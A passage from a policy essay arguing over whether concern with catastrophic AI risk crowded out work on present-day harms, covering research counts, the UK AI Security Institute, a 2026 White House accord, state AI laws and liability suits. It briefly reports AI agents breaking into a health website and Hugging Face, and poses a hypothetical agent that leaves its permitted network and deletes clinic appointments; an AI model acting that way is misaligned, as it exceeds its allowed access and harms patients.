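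The count of safety papers is also a poor measure of attention to catastrophe. Nearly three quarters of them deal with how models work internally, how to attack them, or how to train them to behave as intended. Only 28 of the 2,182 are mainly about keeping control of uncooperative models, deception by models, tests for dangerous capabilities, or biological risk. Much of the work on these topics appears in company reports and preprints, which Silva and Oduro left out. Fear of catastrophe may have motivated some of the other papers, but any company that sells a chatbot has ordinary reasons to want a model that follows instructions and resists attack.

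Roytburg and Miller (2025), in *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research*, studied co-authorship among AI safety and AI ethics researchers. They collected 6,442 papers from twelve conferences, split almost equally between the two fields, and looked at authors with at least two papers. About 83% of collaborations were between researchers in the same field, and 5% of the papers accounted for more than 85% of the connections between the fields. The two groups may be less distinct than these figures suggest, because Roytburg and Miller classified authors by counting keywords in their papers, and by that measure just over half of these authors had used the vocabulary of both fields.

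Safety and ethics researchers can work separately without competing, however. If they seldom work together, the safety field has probably recruited most of its people from elsewhere, such as other areas of machine learning. Still, some new students might have chosen ethics if safety had offered fewer jobs and grants. Finding out would require tracking individual researchers and grants from year to year, which neither study did.

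### Company staff and money

Hiring someone to test AI models for biological weapons risks takes effort from present-day harms only if the company would otherwise have spent the salary on something like a child-safety specialist. It might instead have bought more computing power or not spent the money.

*Real-World Gaps in AI Governance Research* (Strauss, Moure and colleagues, 2025) comes closest to showing that companies shifted their effort. It compares generative AI research from five companies (Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI) and six American universities between January 2020 and March 2025, including 1,178 papers on safety and reliability. The companies increasingly concentrated on training models to behave as intended and testing them before release, and left research on ethics and bias almost entirely to the universities. Only 4% of company papers dealt with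 areas such as medicine, finance, misinformation, persuasion or factual errors. Six company papers covered persuasion, flattery and similar behaviour, and none covered addiction or emotional relationships with a chatbot, which are the subject of several lawsuits against OpenAI and Character.AI.

Strauss and colleagues blame both commercial incentives and what they call "x-risk" ideology. They argue that people who fear a model might act on its own tend to look for the danger inside the model, and so study it in the laboratory instead of studying its users. This is plausible, but they did not measure how much either cause contributed, and the commercial incentives they describe would be enough to explain much of the pattern. A company's records of real use may contain evidence of bias or manipulation that plaintiffs could use in court, so the company has good reason not to publish research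 on them, whether or not anyone there worries about extinction. Universities have no such records, but their figure was not much better, at 6%. The figures also leave out system cards, where companies publish many of their tests for bias and self-harm.

Critics also cite cuts to trust-and-safety and ethics teams, but the timing does not fit very well with the claim that attention to catastrophic risk displaced this work. Elon Musk laid off about half of Twitter's staff in November 2022, including the machine-learning ethics team led by Rumman Chowdhury, ten months before any developer published a frontier safety framework. Microsoft laid off its ethics and society team in early 2023 as part of 10,000 job cuts, while it was rushing to build OpenAI's models into its products. High costs, a new owner and competition to sell chatbots are enough to explain these decisions.

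Teams working on catastrophic risk also lost out. In July 2023 OpenAI set up a "superalignment" team to find ways to control AI more intelligent than people, and promised it a fifth of the computing power the company had secured by then. OpenAI disbanded the team the following May, after both of its leaders resigned. One of them, Jan Leike, publicly complained that safety had taken a back seat to products. Both kinds of safety work seem to have lost resources to product development, since teams working on catastrophic risk should have been fairly secure if they were the ones taking resources from work on present-day harms inside these companies. Anthropic's transfer of engineers to safety projects in November 2026 fits the same pattern in the other direction, because it took resources away from building more capable models.

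The cuts are better evidence for the contrast Lazar and Nelson drew between what companies say about safety and whom they employ. A company that can point to a safety framework may find such dismissals less embarrassing. The framework could legitimize the company in this way even if it cost almost nothing and took no money from anyone.

Developers do not publish budgets that separate severe risks from other harms, so outsiders can say little about how the companies divide their spending. Charitable foundations' grants are public, though. The Ford Foundation gave Gebru's institute $1 million over three years in 2021 and $1.1 million over two years in August 2023, a few months after warnings of extinction received wide press coverage. That November, ten American foundations promised more than $200 million for AI work in the public interest. Foundations decide slowly, so attention to catastrophic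 risk could still reduce later grants. But many donors to research on catastrophic risk were effective altruists, who might well have bought malaria nets rather than funded studies of bias if they had not feared AI.

### The British institute that stopped working on bias

Critics have a stronger case against the British government, which created a body to test AI for every kind of risk and later told it to exclude one kind.

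Britain opened its AI Safety Institute on 2 November 2023, at the end of a summit on AI safety. In *Prime Minister launches new AI Safety Institute*, ministers said the institute would examine all the risks, "from social harms like bias and misinformation" to humanity losing control of AI. They also mentioned tools for checking training data for bias. In an early progress report, the institute announced that Chris Summerfield, a neuroscientist at Oxford, would lead its research on societal impacts.

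On 14 February 2025, under a different government, the technology secretary Peter Kyle renamed the AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute. According to the UK government's *Tackling AI security risks to unleash growth and deliver Plan for Change*, the institute "will not focus on bias or freedom of speech" but on the most serious risks, such as chemical and biological weapons, cyberattacks, fraud and child sexual abuse. Kyle said in the same announcement that the institute's work "won't change", and its chair, Ian Hogarth, said it had concentrated on security from the start. If both were right, the institute had never done much about bias, and the government was mostly withdrawing a promise to work on it rather than ending existing work.

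Michael Birtwistle of the Ada Lovelace Institute, a British research body that studies how AI affects society, said he was "deeply concerned", according to The Independent's *Experts ‘deeply concerned’ as Government agency drops focus on bias in AI*. The AI Now Institute (2025) objected mainly to the new partnership with a Ministry of Defence laboratory, which it took as a sign that the government was turning to military uses of AI.

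Ten days later, Kyle (2025) wrote to the chair of the House of Commons science committee that his department was dealing with bias elsewhere, through its work on AI assurance (ways of checking that AI systems are trustworthy) and through the Fairness Innovation Challenge, a grant competition for new ways to reduce discrimination by AI. The competition had begun in 2023, so it did not replace anything the institute gave up. It paid out a little over £465,000, according to the department's own review, *The Fairness Innovation Challenge* (DSIT, 2025). UKAuthority reported that the government had announced £100 million for the taskforce that became the institute, more than 200 times as much.

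The comparison somewhat exaggerates the imbalance. Testing the most advanced models requires expensive computers and specialists whom companies also want to hire, while Britain already has an equality regulator and laws against discrimination that apply whether or not an employer uses AI. Kyle also mentions other work in his letter without giving its cost. Even so, half a million pounds is a small amount to cite when assuring Parliament that a problem is being dealt with.

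Fear of catastrophe is harder to blame for the change. The government presented it as part of a plan for economic growth, and on the same day announced an agreement with Anthropic on using AI in public services. Three days earlier, US Vice President JD Vance had told a summit in Paris that he had come to talk about AI's opportunities, not its safety. Fortune (2025) noted how similar Kyle sounded to those who wanted governments to be less risk-averse. The Center for AI Policy's *AI Safety Is Becoming AI Security* (2025) also attributes the change to governments coming to see AI as a source of national power and to "safety" acquiring a partisan meaning, at least in America.

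The Center for AI Policy, a Washington group concerned with severe risks, also disliked the new remit. It called the merit of preventing bias debatable and complained that the institute would now deal only with harms that have a culprit, which would exclude an AI system failing while running a power grid. This fear proved largely unfounded, since the AI Security Institute still lists systems that escape human control among its subjects, along with criminal misuse, the effects of AI on society, and manipulation.

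The list also shows that the government did not simply choose the future over the present. Fraud and sexual images of children are present-day harms, and the institute got a new team to work on them with the Home Office. Ministers left out discrimination because they did not regard it as a matter of security or crime. Concern about catastrophe still influenced the outcome. It was the main reason Britain had an institute for frontier AI, and the subjects that had justified creating the institute were the least likely to be cut when its remit narrowed. Without that concern, Britain might have spent the £100 million on fighting discrimination, but it might equally never have created the institute or set aside the money.

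### Shared causes, separate budgets

Many researchers see no need to choose between addressing catastrophic risk and addressing present-day harms. *AI Safety for Everyone* (Gyevnar and Kasirzadeh, 2025) reviewed 383 papers on AI safety, most of them peer-reviewed, and found that the field mostly studies practical faults in existing systems. The largest group of papers deals with models that make mistakes when their data are mislabelled or unusual, and only a few papers discuss existential risk directly. Gyevnar and Kasirzadeh want people to see AI safety as a continuation of safety work in aviation or medicine, with room for researchers who do not expect a catastrophe. They warn that if the public equates AI safety with preventing extinction, people who doubt predictions of extinction may resist safety measures of any kind.

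On this view, the same methods serve both purposes. A technique that makes a model more reliable on unfamiliar inputs could help a hospital's triage tool assess patients unlike those in its training data and help a filter recognise an oddly worded question about viruses.

The review only partly supports this. Gyevnar and Kasirzadeh searched for words beginning with "safe", "robust" or "align", which favoured a broad picture of the field, much as Silva and Oduro's definition favoured a narrow one. A model that is robust to noisy data can still discriminate. Their search also ended on 1 November 2023, before most of the growth in safety papers, and left out the online forums where people who fear catastrophe do much of their arguing.

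A second argument is that ordinary harms can add up to a catastrophe. Kasirzadeh has elsewhere distinguished "decisive" risks, such as a sudden takeover by a superintelligent system, from "accumulative" ones, in which many smaller harms gradually weaken a society until it cannot withstand a shock. *Current and Near-Term AI as a Potential Existential Risk Factor* (2022) similarly argues that the harm existing systems do to politics and society may magnify other threats to humanity. For instance, if AI-generated falsehoods destroyed trust in health authorities, a later pandemic would kill more people, whether or not AI had helped to make the pathogen. Noema's *The Illusion Of AI's Existential Risk* adds that a disaster such as an accidental nuclear launch is more likely to come from a flawed system than from a highly intelligent one, and that work on present problems therefore also protects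 against distant ones.

The accumulative argument gives people who fear catastrophe a reason to care about misinformation, surveillance and concentrated power. It is less helpful to someone rejected for a job by a biased program, because it makes that wrong important mainly as a step toward catastrophe. It is also hard to test, since the work so far mostly describes how such harms might build up without estimating how likely that is.

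The remedies also overlap unevenly. Independent auditors, whistleblower protection and mandatory incident reporting would help with nearly every harm on either agenda. Other measures serve only one agenda and need separate funding, such as screening DNA orders to guard against dangerous viruses, or comparing how a model ranks job applicants with different names to detect discrimination.

Critics can therefore answer that the two fields have common interests but still don't share resources. The researchers mostly work apart, the companies have left the study of bias to universities, and the British government funded the two agendas at very different levels. Roytburg and Miller propose joint research programmes and conferences, but Silva and Oduro worry that readers will take their findings as a reason to absorb research on race into safety on terms the safety field has already set.

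This answer is fair, but it suggests that present-day harms were neglected more than crowded out. By 2025 the British institute had access to advanced models, staff who knew how to test them and a research director for societal impacts. Checking those models for bias in hiring would have added little to its costs. Ministers ruled the subject out anyway, so cutting the institute's work on biological weapons would probably not have brought it back.

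## How evaluations and frameworks affect law and liability

If the law protected victims well, they could worry less about what companies and ministries choose to study. Critics argue that voluntary safety work weakens that protection by leading lawmakers and courts to demand less of developers. Drafts of bills, lobbying positions and court filings give a fair idea of what developers wanted and what they got.

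### The White House accord

The critics' best example appears to be the one-page "White House Accord on Super Intelligence", which executives of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed with President Trump on 29 September 2026. *Trump, top AI leaders agree to voluntary "accord" on AI standards* (Scribner, Mills and Curi, 2026) reports that Trump called the accord "morally binding" and that the House Speaker, Mike Johnson, called its commitments voluntary.

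The accord has four layers. Each company should monitor its models' abilities and alignment during training and use, and an internal team should check that the monitoring works. An independent outside auditor should assess the same controls, and an independent committee of the board should receive the reports and make sure problems get fixed. As National Law Review's *Trump’s AI Accord* points out, there is no penalty for ignoring these steps, no agency to supervise them and no standard for what an auditor must test.

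The accord is also narrow in scope. Its text, quoted at length in The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders*, mentions cybersecurity, biosecurity, chemical threats and models that hack into systems, whereas the commitments companies gave the White House in 2023 included research on bias and privacy. The accord also omits any slowing of development, which Dario Amodei had called for about two weeks earlier. Kimberlee Weatherall, a law professor at the University of Sydney, called the accord "deeply unimpressive" because companies can define safety on their own terms, according to Nautilus' *“Morally Binding” AI Safety Pledge Mocked*.

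Connor Martin used to negotiate binding security agreements with companies at the US Treasury. In the Council on Foreign Relations' *Trump’s AI Safety Pact Is Toothless. But There Is a Path Forward*, he notes that the signatories "believe" each company "should" adopt the four layers. He writes that a government lawyer would strike out both words because nobody can show that such a statement is false. He is mostly right, although the signatories also state near the end of the pact that their companies "are committed to doing this".

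The companies' promises became more specific on 3 December. Each company is to form its internal team and hire an external auditor by 31 December, and to have minimum standards for its controls by 31 January 2027 (Stan, 2026, *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'*). Anyone can check whether a company has hired an auditor, but the auditor has no deadline for finishing its work. The companies also promised only to "aim to" have a board committee review their compliance (quoted in CNA, *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday*).

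The accord may have replaced a planned AI regulator, but it did not replace any rule then in force. President Biden had ordered developers to share safety test results with the government, but Trump revoked that order on the first day of his second term. The White House had drafted an order to create a public-private regulator for AI, but the draft stalled after Mark Zuckerberg of Meta and Jensen Huang of Nvidia publicly objected, according to *报道：谷歌、OpenAI和Anthropic推进成立AI安全组织，最早今年年底启动*, 李's summary of reporting by The Information. The White House then told Google, Anthropic and OpenAI to agree on standards among themselves before the government did more.

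AI Central's *Incumbent Advantage*, an unsigned newsletter article, calls the accord regulatory capture and argues that the companies agreed to less than any of them had publicly demanded. That is fair to say of Anthropic and OpenAI, which had asked for binding oversight, but Zuckerberg and Huang had not. The article's better point concerns the signatories' statement that it may make sense to turn the four steps into law "over time". Companies that already have safety teams and board committees would find such a law easy to obey, whereas a smaller rival would have to pay to set them up. Whether the accord has this effect will depend on what Congress adds to it.

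### Self-regulation and government control

Google, OpenAI and Anthropic meanwhile went ahead with their own body, tentatively named the Standards Authority for Frontier AI, which they hoped to launch by early 2027. It would set standards for testing models before release, reporting incidents and certifying auditors (Stan, 2026, *Google, OpenAI, Anthropic plan a Standards Authority for Frontier AI*). It is based on FINRA, which regulates American stockbrokers.

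The proposed AI body so far bears little resemblance to FINRA. Most brokers who deal with the public must belong to FINRA by law, the Securities and Exchange Commission approves FINRA's rules, and FINRA can fine or expel its members. The AI body would have no government overseer, and its founders have not said how it would enforce its standards. Demis Hassabis, whose essay in July prompted the talks, had proposed government oversight with industry funding, according to Scripps News' *Top AI companies have discussed creating their own standards body*. The three companies had also wanted federal oversight until the draft order stalled.

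Aidan Gomez, who runs Cohere, accused the big American developers of forming a "cartel" under the guise of safety (CNA's *OpenAI, Anthropic and Google working to create AI standards body*). He competes with them, so he has his own reasons to object. In 李's account, a person who had worked with the Frontier Model Forum, the companies' existing safety group, doubted that new organisations solve the problem and said that companies and policymakers sometimes set them up in response to public worry. This criticism is milder than Gomez's but closer to the charge of legitimation.

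The US government intervened with leading AI developers several times in 2026, which would be surprising if safety work simply lulled governments. After Anthropic revealed Claude Mythos Preview's cyberattack capabilities, the White House opposed the company's plan to extend access from roughly 50 companies to 120, according to Platformer's *The Trump administration's AI doomer moment*. Google, Microsoft and xAI agreed to give the government early access to their models. In June, the Commerce Department used export controls to make Anthropic withdraw two models for almost three weeks, and OpenAI limited the initial release of GPT-5.6 at the government's request. An analysis published by Lawfare called the result a licensing system in practice.

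In these cases, evidence of dangerous abilities cost developers sales instead of protecting them. But the interventions also fit Gebru's complaint about national security, because the government was responding to cyberattack and other security risks and made its decisions largely out of public view. Scripps News reported in September that the government had not published which models qualify for its 30-day review or how the review works. Earlier in the year, officials had pressed Republican legislators in Nebraska and Tennessee to weaken or abandon state bills on AI safety and transparency.

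Some officials who resisted regulation also accused the industry of regulatory capture. David Sacks, then Trump's chief adviser on AI, called warnings about the technology a "regulatory capture strategy based on fearmongering" and used this to argue for fewer rules. Gebru makes a similar accusation to argue for more. Both think companies profit from fear, so the accusation alone is little help in deciding which rules would restrain those companies.

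### From published frameworks to legal duties

California's legislative record is the best available evidence of how frameworks affect the strictness of laws. In 2024 the legislature passed SB 1047, which would have required developers of the largest models to take reasonable care to prevent catastrophes and to hire outside auditors every year. OpenAI, Google and Meta opposed it. Anthropic asked for amendments under which the state would mostly wait to act until a catastrophe had happened or was imminent, and would then consider the quality of a developer's safety plan when judging whether the developer had been careful. Legislators accepted several of Anthropic's suggestions, but Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill.

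A year after vetoing SB 1047, California Governor Gavin Newsom signed SB 53, which Anthropic supported. The new law kept the earlier bill's requirement to publish a safety plan but dropped the compulsory audits and the general duty of care. New York's RAISE Act was weakened in a similar way. The version the legislature passed in June 2025 banned the release of models that posed an unreasonable risk of disaster and set fines of up to $10 million, or $30 million for repeated violations. Before signing it that December, Governor Kathy Hochul negotiated changes that removed the ban and cut the fines by 90%.

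The European Union's AI Act places duties on the makers of the most capable general-purpose models. A company can show that it meets these duties by following a code of practice published in July 2025. Google, OpenAI and Anthropic signed the code, xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security, and Meta refused to sign.

| | California SB 53 | New York RAISE Act | EU code of practice |
|---|---|---|---|
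| In force | January 2026 | January 2027 | Duties since August 2025, fines possible since August 2026 |
| Harms covered | More than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in property damage, from one incident | Death or injury on a large scale, or damage in the region of $1 billion | Weapons, cyberattack, loss of control, harmful manipulation, and other risks the company judges systemic |
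| Time allowed to report a serious incident | 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger | 72 hours | 2 to 15 days, depending on the harm |
| Largest fine | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million | 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |

For a company with $10 billion in annual revenue, the maximum fine is $300 million in Europe and $1 million per violation in California. Still, California's SB 53 requires a company to follow its own framework and forbids materially false statements about how it does so. If the company changes the framework, it has to publish the new version and its reasons within 30 days.

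These histories support the critics in one respect, because frameworks gave legislators a template for a law in which the developer writes the document and the state checks that the developer follows it. But the histories don't show that frameworks weakened the laws. SB 1047 also required a safety plan, and Newsom objected in his veto message that the bill singled out models by size and cost without considering how risky their uses were. Lobbying explains the lost provisions at least as well as the frameworks do. After the RAISE Act passed, a political fund backed by the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz and by OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, campaigned against the act's sponsor, Alex Bores.

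The most recent proposals are also stricter than the older ones, which counts against the view that voluntary work wards off binding rules. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) describes three bills before Congress that would let the government block dangerous models and would not override stronger state laws. Two of them rely on independent organisations for testing, much as defenders of today's outside evaluators had predicted. In November Australia's government announced that it would legislate to make frontier developers publish safety frameworks and allow independent evaluation, with "significant penalties" for those that do not (Piper Alderman's *Mandatory AI Safety And Security Protections For Frontier AI*, 2026). It made the announcement on the day it released a review of how OpenAI's agents had got into a government health website. That accident seems to have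 outweighed any delaying effect of the published frameworks.

### Fundamental rights in the European code

The new laws mostly keep the frameworks' narrow scope. The biased hiring model discussed earlier would fall outside both SB 53 and the RAISE Act because no single incident would cause enough damage.

The European Union could have required companies to assess present-day harms. Its AI Act defines a "systemic risk" as one that arises from a model's most advanced abilities and significantly affects the European market, and the definition expressly includes harm to fundamental rights, such as freedom from discrimination. But in March 2025, the experts drafting the Act's code of practice released a third draft that required every company to assess four risks and moved discrimination and other threats to rights to a list that companies could choose to consider. The European office of the Center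 for Democracy and Technology objected that this made assessing such risks optional, and Reporters Without Borders left the drafting process.

The final code partly addresses their complaint. A company must consider risks to fundamental rights when it searches for systemic risks beyond the four required ones, but the company decides whether any risk it finds qualifies as systemic. So far, the complaint appears justified, since OpenAI's framework for the European rules covers only the required four.

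One defence of the drafters' approach is that they were writing for makers of general-purpose models, while the AI Act deals with discrimination in hiring through separate rules for "high-risk" systems, which apply to the companies that make and use the hiring software. These companies are usually better placed to find bias in it, for the same reasons that a hospital can test a triage tool better than the model's developer can. Dividing responsibility this way works only if the separate rules are in force.

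### Bills that would turn safety work into a defence

The critics' case is much stronger where a bill offers developers protection from lawsuits in return for safety work. Illinois's SB 3444, introduced in 2026, would have shielded a developer from liability for "critical harms" if the developer had published a safety protocol and a transparency report on its website and had not caused the harm intentionally or recklessly. WIRED reported in April that OpenAI supported the bill and Anthropic opposed it.

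SB 3444 defined critical harm as the death or serious injury of at least 100 people or at least $1 billion in property damage. It therefore offered developers no protection against a claim by one bereaved family, such as the Raines, and critics cannot cite it as an attempt to block suits over most present-day harms. It would have protected developers against claims over the disasters that frameworks are supposed to prevent. According to Tam, in *United States*, Illinois instead adopted SB 315, which requires audits from 2028.

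California's SB 813 began as a liability shield for AI developers but became much weaker. Under the 2025 version, the state's attorney general would have approved private organisations to certify AI systems, and certification would have given developers an affirmative defence to certain civil claims. The law firm Pillsbury calls this a "certification shield". BillTrack50, a legislation tracker, describes it as a rebuttable presumption of reasonable care, meaning that a court would assume the developer had been careful unless the victim proved otherwise. A committee kept the bill from advancing in May 2025.

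By January 2026, Senator Jerry McNerney had rewritten his bill, SB 813, around "independent verification organizations", and the nonprofit Fathom was the proposal's official source (Office of Senate Floor Analyses' *SB 813*). The bill became law on 9 September 2026 (CalMatters' *SB 813*, 2026). Anthropic and OpenAI both supported it and a companion law, AB 1405, which regulates AI auditors (KultureGeek's *Californie : deux nouvelles lois sur l'IA renforcent les audits et la sécurité*).

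The final version of California's law doesn't require any developer to have an audit. If somebody sues over harm caused by a model, an audit "is relevant to, but not conclusive of" the case, according to the text quoted in Mondaq. *California Establishes First-in-the-Nation Framework For Verifying Independent AI Auditors* describes the exact meaning as unclear but says courts may treat an audit as a mitigating factor. The law's supporters had started with something close to immunity, but the final version only lets a developer mention the audit in court. Legislators evidently saw the danger critics describe, that evaluations could protect developers from liability, and removed most of it.

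### One injury under three rules

A hypothetical case shows how much these differences in wording matter. A wholesaler uses an AI agent to look for cheaper suppliers. The agent breaks into a clinic's booking system and deletes appointments. A patient misses urgent treatment as a result and loses the sight in one eye. Her losses come to $2 million.

The agent's developer has published a framework, and an outside auditor has confirmed that the developer follows it. The framework sets its cyberattack threshold at $1 billion in damage, which the model could not cause. But in the developer's own tests, the agent went outside its permitted network in 1 of every 500 runs. Tighter restrictions would have prevented this and cost $300,000. The developer did not add them because its framework did not require them.

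**Ordinary negligence.** The patient has a good chance of winning. She has to show that the developer owed her a duty, failed to take reasonable care and thereby caused her injury. Under a formula from the American judge Learned Hand, a precaution is necessary if it costs less than the probability of the accident multiplied by the loss. If the tests implied a 25% chance of one such injury, the expected loss was 0.25 × $2 million, or $500,000, which is more than the $300,000 that the precaution would have cost. The developer can tell the jury that it followed its framework and did what its competitors do, but the jury can still find it negligent. In a 1932 case, *The T.J. Hooper*, Hand's court held tugboat owners responsible for lacking working radios although most of the industry did not supply them.

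Under a rule like the final SB 813, which treats compliance as evidence of care, the jury also hears that the developer had an approved audit. The patient replies that the auditor used a framework that doesn't cover small break-ins, and she shows the jury the test results. She probably still wins. Her position is worse under a rebuttable presumption, because the developer starts with the advantage. If she never obtains the test results, she may have no way to rebut the presumption and lose a case she might have won without it.

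**If compliance is a full defence**, the case ends when the developer produces its certificate. The jury never considers the 1 in 500 runs or the $300,000, and the patient bears the loss. The developer also has less reason to pay for the restrictions next time, since its certificate protects it with or without them.

If Illinois's SB 3444 had been law in the patient's state, she could still have sued, because one lost eye is far below the bill's threshold. But if the agent had disrupted dozens of hospitals and 150 people had been seriously injured, the developer could have escaped liability to all of them, and so paid less than it would have for her injury alone, as long as it had published its documents and had not been reckless.

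Courts could also use an audit against the company that paid for it. AB 1405 requires the audit reports it covers to list deficiencies and ways to correct them. If a developer ignored that list and a patient later sued, the list would give the patient's lawyers much of their case.

### How safety claims figure in lawsuits

Plaintiffs suing OpenAI already use safety tests in this way. The Raine family's original complaint relies on OpenAI's system card for GPT-5, without which the family would have had no test scores to cite. GPT-4o, the model Adam Raine used, had scored 100% on handling requests for self-harm instructions when testers asked one question at a time. In newer tests, with conversations of several turns, it scored 73.5%. The family argues that OpenAI's testing had not resembled how teenagers use the model. The newer tests may also have contained harder questions, so conversation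 length may not explain the whole difference.

The Raines later amended their complaint to cite OpenAI's Model Spec, the company's published rules for how its models should behave. They allege that OpenAI weakened its rules on conversations about suicide in the year before Adam's death. Plaintiffs can compare versions of such a document only because the company publishes them.

The family alleges that OpenAI was negligent and that its product was defective. Under California's strict product liability, a maker can owe damages for a defective design even if it took great care, so a framework is little use as a defence to the defect claim. Tests could still help either side show how risky the design was. OpenAI's reported defence relies more on Adam's alleged misuse of ChatGPT.

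California's attorney general sued OpenAI on 16 November 2026 over the break-in at Hugging Face, alleging that it was a foreseeable result of inadequate safeguards. OpenAI's frameworks could help both sides. They are evidence that the company had a system for managing the risks of cyberattack and loss of control, but they also make it hard for OpenAI to argue that nobody could have foreseen the danger.

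The suit that Public Citizen and other nonprofits brought against five developers that month relies heavily on executives' statements. The plaintiffs cite the companies' own warnings that AI could threaten humanity as grounds for blocking further development under California's law against unfair business practices. An early obstacle is that private plaintiffs under that law must have lost money or property. The nonprofits may be able to meet this requirement, because California's Supreme Court has counted staff time that an organisation diverted to counter an unfair practice as such a loss.

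If a developer's system cards are quoted against it in a wrongful-death suit, it may test less or publish less of what it finds. Legislators could respond by making testing and disclosure compulsory, so that companies gain nothing by staying silent. Defenders of liability shields prefer to reward testing with protection from liability, which would have left the patient worse off in the hypothetical case above.

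None of the three suits had gone to trial by early December 2026. So far the safety work appears in them mostly as support for the plaintiffs' claims. The critics worry about how judges and juries will weigh that work, but no judge or jury has yet done so.

### Broken promises as a legal claim

Supporters of voluntary commitments reply that regulators can enforce a public promise. Aalok Mehta of the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington research group, explains in WBOI's *Takeaways from Trump's summit with AI leaders* (2026) that the Federal Trade Commission can act against deceptive business practices, and that a company that breaks a public commitment may have deceived the public. The Cato Institute's *The Joint Commitment on Frontier AI Is an Innovative Solution* adds that audited controls would help courts tell negligence from an accident.

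This power is real, but it depends on how a company words its commitment. The commission has to show that the company made a claim likely to mislead reasonable consumers about something that matters to them. "We will hire an auditor by 31 December" could meet that test, but "We believe each company should" hire one probably could not. The December deadlines are firmer, but the White House published them, so the commission might first have to show that the companies had themselves made the promise to the public. It may also matter that the commission's chairman, Andrew Ferguson, is a vice chair of the task force that runs the accord, since he would be policing a scheme he helps to manage.

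Enforcing promises through deception claims also gives companies a reason to promise less. A developer that replaces "would" with "may", as xAI did in its framework, makes such a claim harder to bring. A regulator that can only enforce promises can do little about harms the company has made no promises about. SB 53 does more to counter weak promises than to cover these other harms, because it requires large developers to publish a framework but lets them leave out any harm short of a catastrophe.

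### Laws on present-day harms

California passed many laws on other AI harms in the same years that lawmakers turned to catastrophic risk, which suggests that attention to catastrophe did not use up their willingness to regulate AI. Two weeks after Newsom signed SB 53, he signed SB 243, which requires operators of companion chatbots to have a protocol for users who express suicidal thoughts and to remind children regularly that they are talking to a machine. Anyone injured by a violation can sue for at least $1,000 per violation. Under SB 53, by contrast, only the attorney general can seek penalties when a developer violates its framework.

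California went further with SB 1119, signed in September 2026, which requires independent child-safety audits of companion chatbots, according to Mondaq's *California Finalizes Next Wave Of State AI And Privacy Regulation*. Audits under SB 813 remain voluntary, even for the most powerful models. The governor received 25 major privacy and AI bills that year and signed 22, according to National Law Review's *California Closes 2026 Legislative Session With Sweeping New Privacy and AI Laws*. The federal Take It Down Act of May 2025 made it a crime to publish intimate images of people without their consent, including images made with AI.

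These laws show that lawmakers can deal with more than one kind of harm at a time, but not that the laws would have been no stricter without the frameworks. In October 2025 Newsom vetoed a bill that would have kept many companion chatbots away from children, and another, the No Robo Bosses Act, that would have limited employers' use of automated decisions to discipline and dismiss workers. He objected that the first might amount to a total ban for minors and that the second was too broad. Neither objection concerns catastrophic risk, although a critic could point out that he had signed SB 53 only two weeks earlier. He signed a new version of the No Robo Bosses Act in September 2026. The California Chamber of Commerce had led the opposition, complaining of vague definitions. Business groups made the same complaint about workplace laws long before AI models were tested for biological weapons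 risks.

Europe's record is more mixed. An amendment to the AI Act that took effect in July 2026 banned "nudification" apps and AI-generated images of child sexual abuse. The ban applies from 2 December, eleven months after the scandal over Grok. The same amendment postponed the rules for high-risk systems, including hiring software, from August 2026 to December 2027. Those rules were supposed to make up for the code's narrow scope, and job applicants whom such software rejects unfairly will now wait sixteen months longer for them. The European Commission argued for the delay on the grounds that the technical standards companies needed were not ready and that businesses needed simpler rules. It did not argue that the frontier developers' frameworks had made the rules unnecessary.
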